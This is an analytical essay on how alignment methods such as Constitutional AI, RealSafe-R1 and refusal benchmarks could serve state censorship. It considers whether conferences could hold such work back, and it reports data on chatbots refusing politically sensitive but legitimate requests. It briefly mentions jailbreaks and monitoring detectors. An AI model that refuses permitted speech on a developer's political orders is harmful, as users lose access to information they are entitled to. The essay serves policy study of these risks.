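In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced human raters' judgements about harm with a model's. They began with a model that would help with almost anything. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then tell the model to point out anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and it replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. When they tell it to rewrite the answer, it advises against the hack. The researchers trained the model on many such rewritten answers.

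In a later stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and a model chooses the better one in each pair according to a written principle. These choices train a reward model, and the rest of the training works as it does with human raters. People still judge whether answers are helpful, but a short list of principles replaces the human labels on harm. Training on human preferences typically takes tens of thousands of labels.

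Bai and colleagues wanted a way to supervise AI systems that may become better than people at some tasks, and to change a model's objective without collecting new labels each time. Avoiding new labels would help a safety team that has just learned of a new hazard, as well as a government ministry that adds to its list of forbidden subjects after a protest. The ministry would also gain some secrecy, because human raters would know what they had been told to prefer and one of them might talk to a journalist.

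In a short passage on broader impacts, Bai and colleagues write that their method, like most methods for controlling AI behaviour, has a dual use. It helps developers train models that behave as their creators intend, and therefore also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". They add that the rewriting stage may be particularly accessible because it doesn't require reinforcement learning, which is hard to set up for a large model. They also worry that developers who rely less on human feedback may release systems that nobody has observed thoroughly.

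This warning by Bai and colleagues comes closer to describing censorship than the InstructGPT paper does, because the danger comes from the developer's intentions. But they don't mention governments or suggest how to reduce the risk. On the previous page, they suggest using the method to change a model's answers to "specific categories of questions", such as by adding heavy caveats to some kinds of advice, and a censor could describe its own use of the method in almost the same words.

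"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes an assistant trained to explain its objections instead of evading the question. That result is less useful to a government censor, who might prefer a chatbot that changes the subject, but the censor could write a principle that trains the model to do so.

Neither impact section mentions censorship, but two famous papers from 2022 can't show what alignment authors usually write today. A fairer check would draw papers at random from recent NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR proceedings and have two people read each one for any mention of censorship or misuse by the developer. Nobody seems to have published such a count. A sample of fifteen papers would give only a rough answer, because even if none of them contained a mention, as many as 18% of all papers still could.

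### RealSafe-R1

Newer work trains models to refuse harmful requests with even less loss of ability. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model that anyone can download and modify, reasons through a problem before answering, but it often complied with malicious requests. *RealSafe-R1*, which ICML lists on its website, describes an attempt to fix this. The researchers gave R1 explicit instructions about when to refuse, had it write 15,000 examples of reasoning that followed them, and trained smaller versions of R1 on the results. The paper reports that the new models resist harmful requests and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training) and still reason as well as before, whereas earlier safety training had often made models worse at reasoning.

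A safety team could use this method to repair a model that someone else released. A censor could also use it, by changing the instructions about when to refuse and having the model write a different set of 15,000 examples. Both would want to preserve the model's reasoning. If censorship made a chatbot bad at mathematics, companies would have a commercial reason to resist it, and a method that avoids this loss removes that reason. Political subjects may be harder to block than weapons, though, because they come up in many innocent questions about history, travel and family.

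### Tests that serve both sides

A test of whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen is of little use to a censor, because it doesn't show how to change the model's behaviour and censors aren't concerned with pathogens. Some other safety tests are more useful to a censor.

*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) includes CNSafe, a test that covers five kinds of risk. Some, such as discrimination and violations of privacy, are also concerns in NeurIPS ethics review. But the category "Content Contravening Core Socialist Values" groups inciting subversion of state power with terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. A government can call peaceful dissent subversion, so a model could do well in this category by refusing to help terrorists, dissidents, or both. The test could help a developer find out whether a model assists with terrorism,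 or help a censor check a chatbot before release.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will assist with information operations, which are organised efforts to mislead the public. It also tries to distinguish caution from censorship, since a model might refuse such requests because they are harmful or because it avoids all talk of politics. The benchmark therefore includes claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting and human-rights documents, and compares how often each model complies with requests involving these claims and benign ones.

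The paper's test claims are useful for exposing censorship in chatbots. A censor's engineers could also run them through their own chatbot to see where it was too candid, but they would gain little. A ministry already knows which subjects it wants to suppress, and it would still need a training method or a filter to suppress them.

### Two readings of the human-rights clause

The NeurIPS clause on work that "could be used" to deny people rights and the ICML test of a "direct connection" to human rights give quite different results for these examples.

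| Work | Could anyone use it to deny free speech? | Does its own application directly restrict speech? |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Yes, by changing the raters' instructions | No; it is a general assistant |
| Constitutional AI | Yes, by changing the principles | No; it is an assistant that declines harmful requests |
| RealSafe-R1 | Yes, by changing the instructions on refusal | No; it refuses malicious requests |
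| CNSafe | Yes, by checking that a chatbot avoids forbidden politics | Probably, since one category includes political speech |
| InfoOps Bench | Yes, by finding where a chatbot is too candid | No; it tests for help with propaganda and can expose censorship |

Read literally, the NeurIPS clause would discourage all five, along with the three researchers' paper and much of the work that stops chatbots from helping people build weapons. Reviewers can hardly apply it that way, and NeurIPS has accepted papers like InstructGPT, which suggests that they don't.

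The narrower reading allows all three training methods and questions only CNSafe. This is nearly backwards, since a test helps a censor less than a training method does. It would also penalise candour. CNSafe stands out because it names a political category and lists what the category contains. If it had called the category "illegal content" and left out the list, a reviewer would probably have let it through.

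### Chinese rules and what chatbots refuse

China provides the best-documented case of a state shaping the output of language models. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules that require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In September 2025, Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it developed with Zhejiang University. According to The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*, Huawei called the model "nearly 100 percent successful" at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics. DeepSeek had no apparent part in the project.

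*Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) describes a model meant to avoid toxic speech, incitement to illegal behaviour and politically sensitive content. Engineers used a single training framework that covered 14 common threats, and the model's success rate fell to somewhat over 40% against jailbreaks. Huawei's success rates don't show which questions the model refused. But the announcement confirms that a developer can treat censorship and ordinary safety as one engineering task, as CNSafe's categories imply.

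Independent tests show more clearly which requests models refuse. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests and changed only whether the setting was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Models developed in China were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. General caution about politics would not explain this difference.

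The requests also varied in whether they would help people act together and whether they supported the government. Chinese-developed models responded more strongly to the prospect of collective action, refusing help with organising more often even when the activity was peaceful and in the government's favour. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern. Censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, because they also refused some requests for criticism that would not have helped anyone organise.

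In *InfoOps Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied on 96% of the benign claims but only 18% of the claims critical of China, the widest gap among nineteen models. Compliance fell by less than 10 points for ten of the models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often on the China-critical claims (83%) than on the benign ones (70%).

A model's overall refusal rate can hide which subjects it refuses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports refusal rates for July to September 2025 of 2.5% for DeepSeek in English, 2.7% for DeepSeek in Chinese and 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These totals alone would make DeepSeek look more open than GPT-4.1, but DeepSeek showed a strong pattern of refusing Chinese political subjects, such as freedom of speech and the persecution of intellectuals.

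### The missing link to a published method

None of these tests identifies the technique that produced the refusals. Liu, Yu and colleagues say they can't tell which part of a model's development was responsible, because Chinese and American models differ in training data and design as well as in the laws their developers must obey.

Some of the censorship may not involve alignment research at all. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics in China. DeepSeek's service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. That error probably comes from a filter around the model, which a company can build without training the model differently. Liu, Yu and colleagues, however, found the gap between Chinese and foreign settings in models that anyone can download, which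 suggests that some restrictions are in the models themselves. Those restrictions would be in every copy, including those used abroad.

Huawei's model is the most promising place to look for a link, since its developers did retrain R1, but no public account seems to trace their framework to a particular paper. In March 2025, six months before Huawei's announcement, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* described a safety-enhanced version of R1 that was also called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. The shared name is a reason to investigate, but it is little evidence of a shared method. The method in *RealSafe-R1* would also have suited Huawei's purpose, as would several others. When many published methods could do the same job, it may be impossible to tell which one a censor used, or whether any single paper made a difference.

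### Following papers into surveillance patents

Computer vision, which trains computers to interpret images, has better records of who used its research. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues used an existing database to link more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the field's leading conference, to more than 23,000 later patents that cited them. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of surveillance terms. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025.

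Patents cited 664 CVPR papers from the 1990s, and surveillance patents cited half of those. For the 2010s, patents cited 2,327 papers, and surveillance patents cited 79% of them. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. In all, Kalluri and colleagues found more than 11,000 surveillance patents that drew on this research.

They also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. According to Nature Asia's summary of the 2025 version, 90% of these papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. The text often obscured this. Some authors wrote that they would use "objects" to include human bodies. One paper on classifying objects never mentioned people in its text, but a figure listed "person" among the classes in tiny print. An ethics reviewer who skimmed that paper would have had little reason to think of surveillance.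 The term "harmful request" in alignment papers can be stretched in a similar way.

A patent that contains a surveillance term may never become a product, and it may cite a paper only as background. The rise from 50% to 79% may also be partly due to the counting rule, which puts a paper in the surveillance group if even one surveillance patent cites it. Roughly half of all the patents were surveillance patents. If each patent had an even chance of being one, a paper cited by one patent would have a 50% chance of being in the group, and a paper cited by three would have about an 88% chance. Papers cited by more patents would therefore look more tied to surveillance even if the share of surveillance patents stayed the same. However, a manual check suggested that the database misses about 22% of the true links between papers and patents, so the absolute counts are probably too low.

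The study is more convincing on how widespread the links are. Kalluri and colleagues looked at institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents. At 74% of them, most of those papers were cited in surveillance patents. The same was true of 83% of countries and 69% of subfields. The United States produced more of these papers than the next several countries combined. If a conference had tried to keep its research out of surveillance by excluding a few institutions, as NeurIPS briefly did with Huawei for legal reasons, it would have missed most of the sources.

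Links between papers and patents appear only years after a paper does. Somebody has to read the paper, develop a product and apply for a patent, and patent offices usually keep applications confidential for about eighteen months. Papers from the late 2010s had had little time to be cited in patents when Kalluri and colleagues did their count. A conference can use the method to see which subfields have contributed to surveillance in the past, but not to assess a paper under review.

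Tracing citations in patents would need adapting for alignment research. A camera company patents its product to keep competitors away, but a ministry that trains a chatbot to avoid discussing a massacre has no such motive and may prefer to leave no record. Researchers could instead check which training methods are cited in patents on content filtering and in the technical reports that Chinese developers publish with their models. This would identify companies that describe their methods openly, but miss any developer that kept quiet about how it trained its model to refuse.

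## Whether reviewers could sort alignment papers by whom they empower

If training methods help a censor more than tests do, a conference could in principle publish the tests at once and hold back the training methods. This approach, differential publication, builds on a broader idea about the order in which people develop technologies, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development.

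### The case for holding some work back

Bostrom conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that the order in which they obtain them would still matter. For example, there is no obvious reason vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World. Engineers are now trying to replace today's encryption before anyone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break it.

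Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggest delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing those that reduce it. Technologies that reduce risk include safety technologies, which modify the risky technology itself; defensive technologies, which protect people from it; and substitutes, which do the same job with less risk. In a note announcing their preprint, they say people usually invoke the idea to manage catastrophic risks, such as those from advanced AI. In the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), they add that the idea requires someone who can foresee or identify a technology's effects and change its timing, which they think is sometimes possible.

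Sandbrink and colleagues wrote mainly for funders, regulators and companies. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give advice that is more relevant to conferences. They suggest that AI researchers with a risky result could put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those tools more openly than the rest of their work.

Sandberg treats alignment research as a clear case for acceleration, because powerful AI could be disastrous if it arrived before anyone knew how to make it safe. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, apply the idea of dual use to alignment. They call its methods "purpose-agnostic tools" that governments and AI developers can use to censor and manipulate. They ask researchers to consider this misuse, not to stop alignment research, and they want better auditing,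 public education and competition between different developers' models.

A supporter of differential publication could combine these positions by arguing that some alignment research might give a regime lasting control over what its citizens can learn, which could itself be a catastrophe. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists "AI-enabled unshakable totalitarianism" among the hazards that could permanently limit humanity's future. On this view, holding back steerability methods while publishing tests for dangerous abilities would serve the purpose of safety research. Delaying publication of the methods by even a year would give people time to build tools that detect hidden censorship.

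For a conference to do this, seven things would have to be true:

- someone can define the two classes of paper;
- a reviewer can tell from the text which class a paper belongs to;
- different reviewers reach the same answer;
- the conference decides before the knowledge spreads;
- refusing a paper changes what a censor can do;
- authors accept the judges as fair;
- the gain exceeds the loss to safety research.

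### Telling the two classes apart

Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, so they define misuse narrowly. A developer or government misuses alignment if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. A ministry that trains a chatbot to avoid discussing a massacre meets the first test. For the second, they cite Elon Musk, who announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with after his chatbot, Grok, gave them.

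This definition covers what people do with a method, but a conference has to classify papers, and the same paper can lead to either use. The conference could instead classify papers by content, holding back methods that change a model's answers and publishing tests that only measure them. Reviewers could apply that rule fairly easily, but it would hold back training methods that stop chatbots from helping people build weapons, which are some of the work the conference would most want to publish.

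Monitoring research is not always safe to publish by this standard either. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss their own method for anomaly detection (spotting unusual inputs or behaviour), which could show that someone is misusing a model or that the model has started doing something unexpected. They acknowledge that such detectors could also "bolster and entrench totalitarian regimes", though they think the benefits outweigh this risk.

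Even expert screeners can fail to see whom a paper will help. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, Ufimtsev was told that the work had no significant military value, and military censors saw no reason to block its publication. American engineers then translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber. The censors' whole job was to keep useful knowledge from a known enemy, whereas a conference reviewer has many other things to check.

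Sandberg thinks that people can foresee a technology's effects more easily when the risk follows from its defining features or when it improves in small steps, and both are true of preference training. Anyone who understands a method for shaping a chatbot's answers can see why a censor might want it. But a censor might want the method in nearly every paper of this kind, so this doesn't help a reviewer choose which papers to hold back.

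Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging the line of research a paper belongs to, because later work may soon fix a single paper's weaknesses. When OpenAI released only part of GPT-2, an early text generator, some critics objected that its output was too hard to control for use in propaganda. Other researchers soon built models that could write an article to fit a given headline.

Judging whole lines of research would also make reviewers more consistent. Two people should agree on whether a paper is about preference training far more often than the NeurIPS committees agreed on ethics flags. Prunkl and colleagues note that institutional review boards also vary widely in their decisions, though they consider a much narrower set of harms. But a conference that judges preference training as a whole must either hold back the safety team's papers along with the censor's or publish both.

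### What a censor already has

A conference usually receives a paper after the research is finished, and often after the authors have posted a preprint. A conference that wanted to withhold a method would have to persuade authors to keep their drafts private for months.

Past attempts to control technology suggest that this would be difficult. Sandberg finds that bans can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when the technology is easy to copy and in demand. In the 1990s, the United States tried to limit the spread of advanced encryption with export controls, but algorithms and code crossed borders too easily. A training method is much closer to an encryption algorithm than to a technology that needs large facilities, such as uranium enrichment.

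Sandberg adds that research itself is more sensitive to bans, because researchers usually work openly and want funding and prestige. A conference that refused steerability papers might therefore discourage some people from starting such work. But several teams may be pursuing the same method, and it becomes public if any one of them releases it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can independently take a harmful step, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge it and go ahead. If ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of posting a method that should stay private, the chance that at least one posts it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

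Shevlane and Dafoe suggest estimating what a would-be misuser gains from publication by asking whether misusers could discover the knowledge themselves or get it from each other, and whether they could understand and apply it. They expect the greatest gains in a "Goldilocks zone" of people capable enough to use a result but not to discover it.

A ministry that can call on its country's leading AI companies is probably above this zone. Preference training has been public for years, and these companies have the staff to improve it. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models give "safe" answers, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the models must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A regulator with requirements this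 detailed does not depend on the three researchers who found a cheaper way to train a chatbot to refuse requests.

A government with no AI engineers, by contrast, could not apply the researchers' paper. Some governments may fall between these extremes, able to adapt a downloadable model but not to invent a better training method. Ball and Hackemann mention reports of state intervention, or attempts to develop politically aligned models, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. They do not establish how capable each government is, so it is unclear which ones a conference could slow down. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that states may be the hardest misusers to affect, but warn against judging publication only by its effect on the most capable ones.

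The ministry may not need better training methods to censor the chatbot, because it could put a filter around it instead. Ball and Hackemann compare three points at which a developer can control a model. Filtering the data for the first round of training takes a lot of computing and expertise, but changes what the model knows. Later training, including training on preferences, takes less. Controls applied while people use the chatbot, such as hidden instructions or a filter that blocks certain answers, are the easiest to change and can cost almost nothing, but their effect is superficial.

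So refusing the three researchers' paper would probably make little difference. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept this as an excuse for publishing it. They want researchers to disregard arguments that a paper adds little to the existing literature or that another group will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good reply to the individual author. It is also a reason to give the decision to a conference, which can set a rule for thousands of teams.

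Preference training is already public, so even a rule for the whole field could only slow further improvements. The rule's value therefore depends on what censors still lack.

Censors lack a way to make a model's refusals permanent. Ball and Hackemann note that changes made in later training are fairly shallow, so others can train them away or get around them. Citizens who download a censored model may therefore be able to recover some of the answers it was trained to refuse. But safety teams also want permanent refusals, because people can strip out the safeguards that stop a downloadable model from helping to build a weapon. Withholding papers on how to make refusals permanent would hinder censors the most, but it would also do the most damage to safety research.

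### What defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe weigh how much publication helps misusers against how much it helps defenders. They ask whether defenders would have had the knowledge anyway, how many more people would work on a solution, and whether an effective solution exists and can reach those who need it. In computer security the answers often favour publication, because companies can usually repair a flaw quickly. They tentatively conclude that the case for publication is weaker in AI research, because misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits that can't be patched, such as recognising people by their voices.

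Whom the three researchers' paper empowers depends on the misuse. Chatbot developers defend against someone who wants instructions for making a poison, and the paper gives them cheaper protection. But the people defending against the ministry are citizens and journalists, who have no access to its training process. Learning how developers train refusals does not necessarily help them get around those refusals. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about nuclear weapons, which is that a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

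Tests that expose censorship, by contrast, help users more than the ministry. The ministry would learn little from them, but users could learn what their chatbot is leaving out. Research on getting around refusals is harder to classify, because it would help both a citizen asking about the massacre and a person asking for the poison.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the other benefits of open publication, including scientific progress and letting outsiders see some of what laboratories are doing. Readers know whose preferences shaped InstructGPT, for example, because OpenAI described its raters in a paper. If conferences refused such papers, companies would keep training their models but would have less reason to explain how.

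### A hypothetical screening round

As a hypothetical example, suppose a conference receives 1,000 alignment papers and should hold back 100 of them. If its reviewers catch 70% of those 100 and wrongly hold back 10% of the other 900, they hold back 160 papers, 90 of them wrongly, and miss 30.

These reviewers are quite good by the standards of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, but more than half of their refusals are mistakes. Nine times as many papers should be published as held back, so even a low error rate on the larger group produces many wrong refusals.

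Nobody knows how many alignment papers a conference ought to hold back. If the right number were 20 and the reviewers were just as accurate, the results would be worse:

| | 100 papers ought to be held back | 20 papers ought to be held back |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly stopped | 70 | 14 |
| Wrongly stopped | 90 | 98 |
| Missed | 30 | 6 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 56% | 88% |

Whether the screening is worthwhile depends on how much good or harm comes from stopping a paper. Let B be the average benefit of stopping a paper that should be held back, and C the average harm of stopping one that should be published. In the first case, the screening does more good than harm only if 70B is greater than 90C, so B must be more than about 1.3 times C. In the second case, B must be more than 7 times C.

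Preprints would reduce both the benefit of a correct refusal and the harm of a wrong one. A refusal does little to stop the ministry if the paper is already online, but safety researchers can also post a paper that was wrongly refused. The two effects may not cancel out, because a refusal can hinder a busy safety team more than a determined censor. The papers reviewers miss are also a problem if several methods do the same job, since the ministry needs only one that works.

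A conference could reduce wrongful refusals by sending all 160 papers to a second panel. If that panel were equally accurate and made its errors independently, it would confirm 49 of the 70 correct refusals and only 9 of the 90 mistaken ones. The conference would then miss 51 of the 100 papers it wanted to stop. In practice the second panel would probably repeat some of the first panel's errors, because it would read the same papers with the same information.

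### Whether conferences should judge political uses

Some people would object to this kind of screening however accurate it was. They would say that a conference should judge science and leave politics to others. Its authors and volunteers live under governments that disagree about speech, and expertise in machine learning does not qualify anyone to decide which restrictions on speech are legitimate. Reviewers who could stop a paper for helping the wrong government might also use that power against research or countries they disliked.

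Prunkl and colleagues warned in 2021 that impact requirements could polarise researchers along political or institutional lines. They also describe the 2015 study that measured internet censorship through people's browsers without their consent. After long debates, the program committee of SIGCOMM, a networking conference, published the paper with an opening statement noting the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues conclude that oversight can be less effective when a community has not yet agreed on its norms. The SIGCOMM debate was about how the researchers had treated people during the study, and agreeing on which governments may shape a chatbot's answers would presumably be harder.

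The boycott over the NeurIPS sanctions rule is another reason for caution. Chinese scientific bodies objected to the rule even though the conference had attributed it to American law. NeurIPS would not have that excuse if it rejected papers because its own reviewers disapproved of how a government might use them.

Others would reply that declining to judge is also a choice. When a conference accepts a paper, it gives the method readers and prestige. If it never asks who will use steerability methods, it mostly helps whoever can already train and run large models. Ball and Hackemann complain that researchers "unquestioningly" interpret alignment as positive. A paper on training refusals can therefore pass as safety work without anyone asking who decides what the model refuses. Besides, NeurIPS already judges some political uses through its rules on weapons and human rights.

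This reply shows that a conference cannot avoid affecting politics, but not that its reviewers would make good political decisions. A conference can reasonably decline to answer a question it expects to answer badly, as long as it doesn't claim that declining has no consequences.

A conference might have more success if it relied on a standard it did not write. Ball and Hackemann base part of their definition of misuse on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, because virtually every state is formally committed to it. A conference that cited the declaration could at least deny that it was imposing one country's values. But governments that censor also say they respect human rights, so someone would still have to decide whether a particular restriction breaches them. Shevlane and Dafoe say that rules on disclosure should come from a legitimate process. For censorship, that process would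 presumably have to include researchers from the countries whose governments are most likely to object.

### More limited measures

A conference could do several things short of refusing papers, and most of them avoid some of the seven conditions.

| Measure | Conditions it avoids | What it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ask authors to name misuse by developers | Sorting papers into classes, deciding before the knowledge spreads, hindering a censor | Agreement on what counts as an adequate answer |
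| Set conditions on releasing code or weights | Most of the loss to safety research, since the paper still appears | Acting before release, some effect on censors, and fair decisions about access |
| Recruit specialist reviewers | None if they can stop papers; the same as for naming misuse if they only advise | Specialists whom authors accept as fair |
| Use structured risk sheets | The same as for naming misuse | Authors who assess their own work candidly |
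| Promote protective work | Identifying harmful papers and hindering a censor directly | Agreement on which work protects people |

The simplest change would be for the checklist to ask whether the people who train or run a model could use the method against the model's users, and what they would need to change. Nearly everyone who writes a steerability paper would have to answer yes to the first question, but their answers to the second would differ. The three researchers would write that a censor needs to change only the guideline and the prompts. Another team might explain that its method works only with a large collection of biology questions. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "sufficiency" for how much of what a misuser needs is already in the publication. Authors could still copy each other's answers, as they do with impact statements, but a reviewer could check a specific claim about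 what the method requires.

Conditions on release rely on different parts of a publication helping different people. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a strong idea is most useful to groups that could almost have discovered it themselves, while code helps less capable groups and trained weights help those who cannot afford the training. Holding back the code might therefore slow a moderately capable government while safety teams kept learning from the paper, but the delay might be short. After OpenAI held back its larger GPT-2 models, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that partial publication was futile. Skilled students could therefore replicate the model, though not everyone could.

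The conference would also have to choose what to restrict. The weights of a chatbot that refuses to help with weapons are not much use to a ministry that wants a chatbot to refuse other requests. The code that generates training examples from a list of rules would be more useful, because the ministry could supply its own list. Somebody would have to decide who may have the code, a problem biologists failed to solve for the bird flu papers.

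Specialists could make it more likely that someone notices a risk. Prunkl and colleagues report that in the British experiment with risk registers, none of the nanoscience researchers addressed future effects on society, and most listed fairly minor risks such as laboratory safety. Those who considered larger effects in more depth had involved specialists from other disciplines. For papers on steering chatbots, a conference could recruit people who study censorship. Nishi and colleagues also recommend matching ethics reviewers more closely to a paper's field, because authors tend to dismiss criticism they think rests on a misunderstanding. However, if these specialists could stop papers, all seven conditions would apply, and the choice of specialists would become a political dispute.

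Hendrycks and Mazeika's risk sheet has 15 questions, including which hazards the work reduces, in what future situation it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life, and whether it depends on human reliability. Another question asks authors to name a way their work could bring existential risks closer. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer decides whether a paper is relevant to reducing existential risk, so a conference could not simply add up the answers and reject papers with low scores.

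They mentioned totalitarian regimes when they filled in this sheet for their own anomaly detector. The sheet can therefore lead authors to think about powerful users, which ordinary impact statements seldom do. But these authors dismissed the risk in one sentence, saying that "the myriad benefits" outweighed it. An independent reviewer might have asked them for reasons.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend that researchers report a method's effect on general abilities alongside its effect on safety. They point out that training on human preferences can make a model more capable in general, partly because users prefer smarter models.

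A conference could adapt this idea to steerability. Authors would use their method to train a model to refuse some harmless subject, such as a fictional battle, and report whether it worked as well as it did for weapons. A method that worked only for weapons would be less useful to a censor, and reviewers could discuss a measurement instead of guessing. But most methods would probably work equally well for both, and publishing the results would show the ministry which ones suited its purpose.

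Conferences could also promote work that protects people. Sandberg thinks this approach deserves more attention, partly because it turns the unilateralist's curse into an advantage. If several funders overlook a useful safety technology, another that recognises its value can still pay for it. A conference could offer prizes or a special track for tests that detect hidden censorship, even if other conferences ignored them. A poor choice would waste some attention but wouldn't suppress anyone's paper. Sandberg expects less resistance to new funding than to restrictions, except where people see one group's gain as another's loss. A prize would probably meet little opposition, but the ministry could still use every training method the conference published.
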